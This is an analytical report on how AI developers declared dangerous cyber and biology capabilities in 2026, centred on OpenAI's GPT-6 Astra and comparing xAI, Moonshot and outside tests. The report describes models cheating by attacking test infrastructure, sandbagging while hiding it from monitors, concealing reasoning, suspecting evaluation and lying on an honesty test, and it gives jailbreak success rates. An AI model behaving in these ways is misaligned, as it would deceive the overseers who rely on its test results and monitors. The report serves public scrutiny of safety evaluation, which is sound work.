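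On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It promised to release the model "soon" but would not give reporters a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The large training run had restarted four days earlier.

OpenAI released the model publicly as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that the general version helps with secure coding and fixing flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI initially gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through Daybreak, its access programme for security work.

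When OpenAI tested the model with requests to demonstrate attacks, the general version completed 2.4% of them and the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Both versions have the same underlying ability but different safeguards, so anyone who reliably bypassed the general version's safeguards could use much of the capability OpenAI had reserved for the defenders.

### The evidence for the rating

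OpenAI replaced the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, two of the tests behind its High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, with harder benchmarks and long trials against real software. Newer models did so well on the two older tests that their scores no longer showed any difference between models.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning setting. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and is scored on how far it gets towards a working attack. The result is only indirect evidence for a Critical rating, which concerns the ability to find flaws that nobody has described yet.

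OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the target flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 severe V8 flaws that became public after the end of Astra's training data. Astra's best success rate on this set was 31.5%, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, reached 5.5%.

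The fall from 100% to 31.5% probably exaggerates how much Astra relied on memory, because OpenAI scored the two tests differently. On ExploitBench, Astra got full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. The 31.5% appears to be an average over repeated attempts, since 31.5% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. A model with a 31.5% chance on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts about 85% of the time. Astra's equivalent score was probably lower than 85%, because some flaws are harder than others, but it would still have been well above 31.5%.

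During the tests on the fresh set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are more relevant to the Critical definition than either score, because the model found the flaws by itself.

The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on widely used, well-protected software. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and a goal. They could supervise it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a separate trial, it gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

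The security company Irregular, which had been unimpressed by GPT-5.3-Codex, also tested Astra and found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
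| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's own internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra's successes in Irregular's tests included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own trials, in which Astra defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular may have given Astra less time or fewer resources.

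OpenAI based the rating on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, so it seems to have relied on that part of the definition. The published evidence clearly shows that Astra can do this without human guidance. It less clearly shows that Astra can do it in "many" hardened critical systems, because OpenAI described only two successful trials of its own and the framework does not specify how many are enough. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's results and stopped at "cannot rule out".

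OpenAI instead chose the interpretation with the more burdensome consequences, which makes the rating more believable. It also rated GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna High rather than Critical, because Sol was not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did worse.

### What the safeguards could and could not do

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without anyone asking it to. On misuse by people, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a cybersecurity test designed to get past a model's training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

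Astra did improve on earlier GPT models, but the comparison somewhat overstates by how much. Automated attackers had written the prompts specifically to defeat those earlier models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly. OpenAI also included prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks.

Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight of them would get past the model's own refusals about half the time. The test did not include the other defences, such as classifiers that can block an answer and reviews that can lead to a ban. OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks with the full system in place. It found new ones that produced help with attacks, and said it had added protections against them. Four outside red-teaming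 firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

For the second danger, OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

That result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Astra may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. When OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in about 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully how the test related to Astra's training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

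OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning, and can stop a task that looks dangerous. But the monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the release and acknowledges that models like Astra could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions.

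The weakness matters less for cyberattacks than for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the surrounding systems in the cheating test, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack, even when Astra tried to hide what it was doing. Sandbagging is much harder to catch because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it is deliberate. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of programming tasks and hide it, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor flagged only 2.1% of cases.

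Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, can make threshold ratings unreliable. OpenAI concluded from tests that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and those conclusions could be wrong if Astra sandbagged. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to sandbag in these experiments, so they show that it could do so undetected, but not that it did so in the real tests. The Critical cyber rating is less vulnerable to this problem, because a model cannot fake a working attack by underperforming.

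### How credible the warning was

OpenAI warned the public 27 days before it released Astra, while it was still uncertain. Most earlier declarations appeared on the day of release or later. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The warning also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed research and restricted a product it wanted to sell. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The Hugging Face incident would have led to some of these measures even without the Critical rating, but the additional monitoring of all Astra's work with tools was a direct result of the 7 August finding.

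OpenAI also benefited commercially. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and listed the 100% score on ExploitBench beside its results in mathematics and reasoning. OpenAI was thus advertising the model with a score that also served as evidence of danger, and the post omitted the system card's earlier warning that contamination might have inflated that score.

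The weaker part of OpenAI's case is its release of the model two days after confirming the rating. The timing would be reasonable if OpenAI had already finished strengthening its safeguards, which it had been doing for weeks before the confirmation. But outsiders had only two days to scrutinize the decision. They learned on 1 September that OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI published the detailed evidence, in the system card, when it released the model.

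OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to approve Astra's release. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on an internal report, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The company published a summary of the report but withheld details that could help attackers. It did not say in either of its August announcements what refusal rate or test result would allow it to release Astra, so outsiders had no fixed standard for judging the decision.

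Outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute did not directly test whether the model could do so. The institute also had too little time to complete its planned tests of Astra working as an agent, which is how the model would carry out a cyberattack. A longer delay might have allowed the institute to finish them.

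Early reactions focused mostly on the pause. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). His objection applies even if OpenAI handled Astra perfectly, because one company's pause does not bind its competitors and the company can end it whenever it chooses.

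Governments had few ways to act on the warning. The White House was still developing a process for assessing models before release. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress in July, that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models. Its supporters were responding to that summer's hacking incidents, not to the Critical rating. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the announcement as an AI hazard in *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026). It considered the potential for harm credible but relied on OpenAI's own assessment, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

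After the release, critics focused on whether OpenAI could control Astra. The AI publication Transformer called the model's characteristics "a recipe for a model that is very hard to monitor or control", though it gave OpenAI some credit for its evidence on alignment. It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked. Williams's job gives his concern weight, but the quotation doesn't include evidence that would let others assess it.

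Campus Technology was more sympathetic, stressing that OpenAI had slowed development and strengthened its protections before releasing the model. But it also observed that monitoring was becoming harder just as it became more important. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Measures meant to keep the model's abilities from attackers would therefore sometimes hinder security teams using the same abilities to fix flaws.

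On balance, the announcement of 7 August was a credible warning about what Astra could do, because OpenAI gave it early, changed its work in response and later published substantial evidence. OpenAI's assurance on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient deserves less confidence, because the company had a commercial interest in that conclusion and outsiders could examine its reasons only once the model was on sale. If OpenAI had published the system card even two weeks before the release, independent testers would have had a chance to find mistakes while the launch could still be delayed.

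OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios, and will have to decide whether to keep the rule that stops all work on a Critical model. That rule would also stop the tests and alignment research needed to make the model safer, which is a good argument for replacing it with a selective pause like the one OpenAI used for Astra. But the new version would need to state which work may continue and who decides when the rest can resume, since OpenAI settled both questions for Astra as it went along.

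## Developers of comparable models that declared less or nothing

xAI, Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba also build large general-purpose models, but they have generally published less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the level of capability they consider dangerous.

A developer may make no declaration for several reasons. It may have no safety framework, and so no threshold for its model to cross. It may have a framework but publish no test results, or publish results and conclude that the model is below the threshold. It may also add safeguards because of what the model can do, without stating whether the model has crossed a threshold.

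| Situation | Example | What outsiders still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | DeepSeek R1 | Whether the company tested for dangerous abilities privately |
| Framework, but no published results | Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | How the model scored |
| Published results, with a finding that the model is below the threshold | xAI's Grok 4.6, for biology and chemistry | Where the threshold is |
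| Safeguards, but no finding about a threshold | xAI's Grok 4 | Whether xAI could rule out serious help with a biological weapon |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks, including those of Meta, Amazon and xAI but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found nothing about safety tests in DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1. Meta wrote that experts had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it gave no numbers and few details. These gaps are not evidence that either model was dangerous or safe. DeepSeek may have run no tests, run tests and found nothing alarming, or found something alarming and kept it private.

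### xAI's filters and its missing threshold

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no detailed results, Fortune (2025) reported.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025, reports that Grok 4 scored 60% through the company's API and 71% in its consumer product on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Human experts average 22.1%. xAI called the model's biology skills its "area of highest concern" and added filters against biological and chemical weapons to all its products.

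xAI did not say that Grok 4 had crossed a threshold, and its framework gave it no capability threshold to cross. In its Risk Management Framework of the same date, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test called MASK. A model could answer every virology question correctly and still meet both limits.

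Grok 4 Fast exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty when it answered without reasoning first. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model lied in 63% of cases in this mode, compared with 47% when it reasoned. Adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the 63% rate only to 54%. xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to leave reasoning on, but the card does not mention the limit. The company may have applied the limit only to the reasoning mode.

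Some readers count the Grok 4 card as a declaration. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a 2025 essay, lists xAI with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that say their models might have dangerous biology capabilities. xAI's actions support this reading, since it added the filters in response to the model's biology skills. But xAI also wrote that high scores do not necessarily mean more risk, and it never said it could not rule out that the model would give serious help with a weapon.

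xAI gave reasons for doing less about other dangers. Outside testers had found that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying out a whole cyberattack, so the company relied on refusals. It did not test for nuclear or radiological weapons, because governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials.

In April 2026, xAI released another model. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says it has "safeguards appropriate for its capability threshold" but does not say which threshold. xAI argued that the model did not substantially increase cyber risk because it did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". This reasoning is weak because the frontier already included GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity two months earlier, so a model could stay within the frontier and still be dangerous.

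The company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, made its clearest statement in August 2026, when its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) placed the model "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on biological and chemical knowledge, referring to the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. SpaceXAI took the scores as a sign that the model offers limited practical help to someone who already has training. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, who might gain more.

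Outsiders cannot tell how far below the thresholds Grok 4.6 is. In the December 2025 version of the framework, written to comply with California's new law, xAI (2025) promised to outline quantitative thresholds. In the version in force since 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" when explaining how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but gives no figures there. In the same document, xAI says that frontier models in general can already give "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and running cyberattacks. This would be close to a declaration if xAI had said it about a particular Grok model.

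SpaceXAI made its next release, Grok 4.7, in September. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) says the model has the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company claimed record scores on two tests of how well models block malicious requests, including SpaceXAI's own HackerBench. These tests measure how well the safeguards work, not what the model could do without them.

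### Similar scores, different statements

OpenAI and SpaceXAI reached opposite conclusions about models with similar virology scores. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test with its safeguards off, and SpaceXAI placed it below the company's own thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored about 61% when SecureBio gave it a virology test with almost the same expert baseline, and OpenAI determined that it met the High threshold for biology.

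The six-point gap may not mean much, because different organisations ran the tests and may have used different questions. But the scores are not evidence that Grok 4.6 knows less virology, so the companies' standards and other evidence probably explain more of the difference in their findings.

The two companies could both be right. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold despite a similarly strong virology result, but it also had red-teamers judge how much practical help the model gave. The biology evidence in the Grok 4.6 card comes from standardised tests, without a trial of novices or a red-teaming exercise on planning an attack, so it supports SpaceXAI's finding less well than Google's evidence supported Google's.

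The closest match in cybersecurity is on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 without safeguards and, where it could, took other models' results from their developers' system cards.

| Model | CyberGym | Developer's position on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | Treated as High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | No threshold, but restricted access |
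| Grok 4.6 | 79.7% | Safeguards, with no finding about a threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | No threshold |

Grok 4.6 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.9 points, or about 59 of the benchmark's 1,507 vulnerabilities. A gap that small could come from differences in the software around the models or the number of attempts.

The two companies' models were much further apart on CVE-Bench, one of the tests behind OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. Grok 4.6 scored 39.8%, while GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI kept below High, had scored 87%. The companies may have used different versions of the test or different scoring rules, so the scores may not be comparable. If they are, Grok 4.6 would have fallen well short of OpenAI's standard.

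SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 improved mainly at defensive work. Its score for fixing security problems in code rose 9.3 points over Grok 4.5, compared with 4.6 points on CVE-Bench and 0.7 on CyberGym. The company gave outside testers an unrestricted version of the model and says they confirmed its findings. This evidence makes the lack of a cyber declaration easier to defend than the biology finding.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

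Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. It released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps.

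The model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

Before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the decision in the context of growing fears that autonomous AI will make hacking much easier.

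The removal lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled its failure rate but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33%. Moonshot may have used ExploitBench, since Kimi K3's result on that benchmark is close to 33%. If so, the comparable score for Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, is 100%.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch. Unlike many declarations, the account gives the score before and after the safeguard. But Moonshot does not appear to have published a threshold, so readers cannot tell what score it would have considered too dangerous to release, or why it accepted 81%.

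### Why a declaration means something else when anyone can download the model

When Anthropic or OpenAI declares that a model may have crossed a threshold, it usually adds that its safeguards will contain the danger. The 2025 essay on safeguards says a company can argue that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. For biological weapons, the second argument requires the company to block misuse of its service and to keep attackers from getting the weights, and a developer that publishes the weights can do neither.

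When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Forkast pointed out that users can quickly remove a downloaded model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Moonshot also cannot recall or patch downloaded copies, whereas Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 offline in June and OpenAI could patch the jailbreaks that testers found in ChatGPT Agent.

A declaration about such a model would therefore be most useful before the developer publishes the weights, when it could still lead them to delay or cancel publication. Afterwards, defenders could still learn from it what attackers now have, but the developer could no longer effectively limit use. This also gives developers of open-weight models a strong reason to avoid thresholds, since a High rating under a rule like OpenAI's, which requires safeguards before release, could force them to keep the weights private. Nothing published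 shows that this influenced Moonshot.

Ruling out a danger is harder too, because the developer has to consider what other people might add to the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more of the training that follows the initial phase. That training raised the hacking score from 33% to 90.5% before Moonshot removed the cyberattack material. The government testers had measured Kimi K3 accurately in July, but anyone with Moonshot's resources and methods could have turned the same public weights into a model far better at hacking by October.

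Removing dangerous material from training data is one of the few safeguards that remain in every copy of a model, though someone with the skill and computing power could undo it by training the model on the missing material. Removal might work better for biological weapons than for hacking, because the relevant texts are scarcer.

Safeguards can also matter more than differences in ability. OpenAI's general version of Astra completes almost no requests to demonstrate attacks. An ordinary criminal might get more help from a weaker model with its refusals removed, so a rating based on ability alone could wrongly rank Astra as the more dangerous of the two.

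One clear advantage of open weights is that outsiders can check the developer's claims. Maier noted that nobody outside Moonshot could verify its figures until the weights came out. After that, any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the tests. Outsiders cannot check METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic in this way.

Declarations by closed developers may also give notice of what downloadable models will soon be able to do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If that gap holds for Astra's hacking skills, a downloadable model could match them between January and April 2027. The gap could shrink if developers copy abilities from closed models. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot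 of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

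## Whether later tests bore the declarations out

A company that says it cannot rule out a danger may be acting sensibly even if the danger later turns out not to exist. Since the first declarations, outside researchers have published a large laboratory trial of novices, which found little sign of the large effect that the 2025 biology declarations warned might exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested two models that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability, and its results largely support that rating.

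### The laboratory trial of novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outscore 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether this would help a novice at a laboratory bench (METR, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), including the senior author who wrote the METR account, tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

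Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

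Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

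The trial was too small for a procedure that so few people could finish. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

People who had studied the subject also expected AI to make more difference than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Many informed outsiders therefore shared the companies' concern in 2025, which supports the companies'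 caution even if the danger was smaller than they feared.

The trial was not entirely independent of the industry, because one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Forum, and that study appears to be this trial. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the result did not support the companies' warnings.

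### Why computer-based studies found large gains

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped novices a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On a virology test where experts averaged 22.2%, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

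| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Tasks | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of written and coding problems |
| Safeguards on the models | Safety classifiers off | On |
| Main result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Main result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| 95% confidence interval | Ratio of success rates: 0.24 to 2.62 | Ratio of odds: 2.63 to 6.87 |

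The novices' accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half with AI, which is a large gain. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

The two studies are compatible because a novice at a computer can copy a correct answer without understanding it, while a novice in a laboratory has to carry it out by hand over several days and notice when something has gone wrong. On the computer tasks, the models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so some participants would have done better by handing in the model's answer. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it.

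The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, so participants with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. These participants used models without safety classifiers, so safeguards do not explain the weaker laboratory result.

Much of AI's benefit on the computer tasks may have come from helping participants find information. In one virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and those with AI did no better than those without (53.4% and 58.2%). The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

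Automation could weaken the barrier that novices met in the laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that also require software skills, includes a trial in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a procedure for assembling DNA and a laboratory robot carried it out successfully. Someone with access to such a robot would need less manual skill but would still have to obtain the materials and recognise when the procedure had failed.

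### What the trial implies for the 2025 declarations

Claude Opus 4 was available to participants from the first day, so the laboratory trial is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's declaration. The results don't support the claim that the model could greatly help novices, but they are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it could not rule this out. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the highest acceptable uplift in its own planning trial, and the upper end of the laboratory estimates is just below that. The comparison is rough because the planning trial scored written plans, while the laboratory trial measured practical success.

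The trial also differed from the situation Anthropic had in mind. Participants had at most 156 hours, whereas Anthropic assumed that an attacker might have up to a year. They did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or link the separate tasks into one continuous process. They could also switch between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the result does not isolate the effect of Opus 4.

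The evidence on the other two declarations is less direct. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think among the models they provided, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Participants did have o3, which OpenAI had considered almost as capable in biology as ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence about novices therefore looks accurate. Statements that the danger was real, such as Barak's, have less support.

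The companies' later and firmer statements are harder to check. OpenAI now says its newest models "meet" the High threshold, and Anthropic treats several of its models as able to help novices with known weapons. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the earlier trial cannot disprove these statements, but it does show that high scores on biology tests are not enough to establish them.

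The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer, Reflection, asked a small number of novices to use one of two 2026 models, its own Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work. The group with Beam scored lower. Because both groups had an AI model, the trial indicates which model helped more but not whether either was better than a web search. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

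### The UK institute's hardest cyber test

In September, AISI had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent before OpenAI released it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a new, harder test of that model and its successor. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it contains no planted way in.

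Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for it. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the company's research systems and gave them no further guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a 75% success rate would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in 12 runs in a row.

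GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its previous simulations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

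Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.
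- A Windows feature that protects login credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The models' goal was to obtain such a credential.
- The software lacked security fixes issued since September, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

Testing without safeguards is a fair way to check a capability rating, though it shows little about what an ordinary user could do with the public version. The lack of defenders in AISI's test is a more serious limitation, because an attack lasting 15 hours might give a security team time to notice it, and the test could not show whether one would.

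According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results mainly concern the part of OpenAI's definition about carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish. The models' research and tool-building support the claim of novelty, but the router mistake weakens the evidence that they could complete the whole attack. One simulated network also cannot represent hardened targets in general.

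AISI's strongest evidence for the rating is the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol High and the two Astra models Critical, and a test OpenAI did not design separated them the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found a similar gap, but Irregular did that work with OpenAI.

Outside evidence also supports Anthropic's April warning about Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview. AISI took this as a sign that such skills came from general progress rather than something specific to one model. That makes the danger more credible, but it also means restricting a single model could only briefly delay the spread of these skills.

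Google said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the cyber critical capability level. AISI expects to test other developers' models but has not published Zero Energy results for Argon, so Google's statement has not yet had a comparable outside check.

### Attacks and accidents in the real world

Reports of AI-assisted attacks increased only late in 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" still to come. Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both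 statements can be true if attackers were using AI more often while the total number of attacks grew more slowly.

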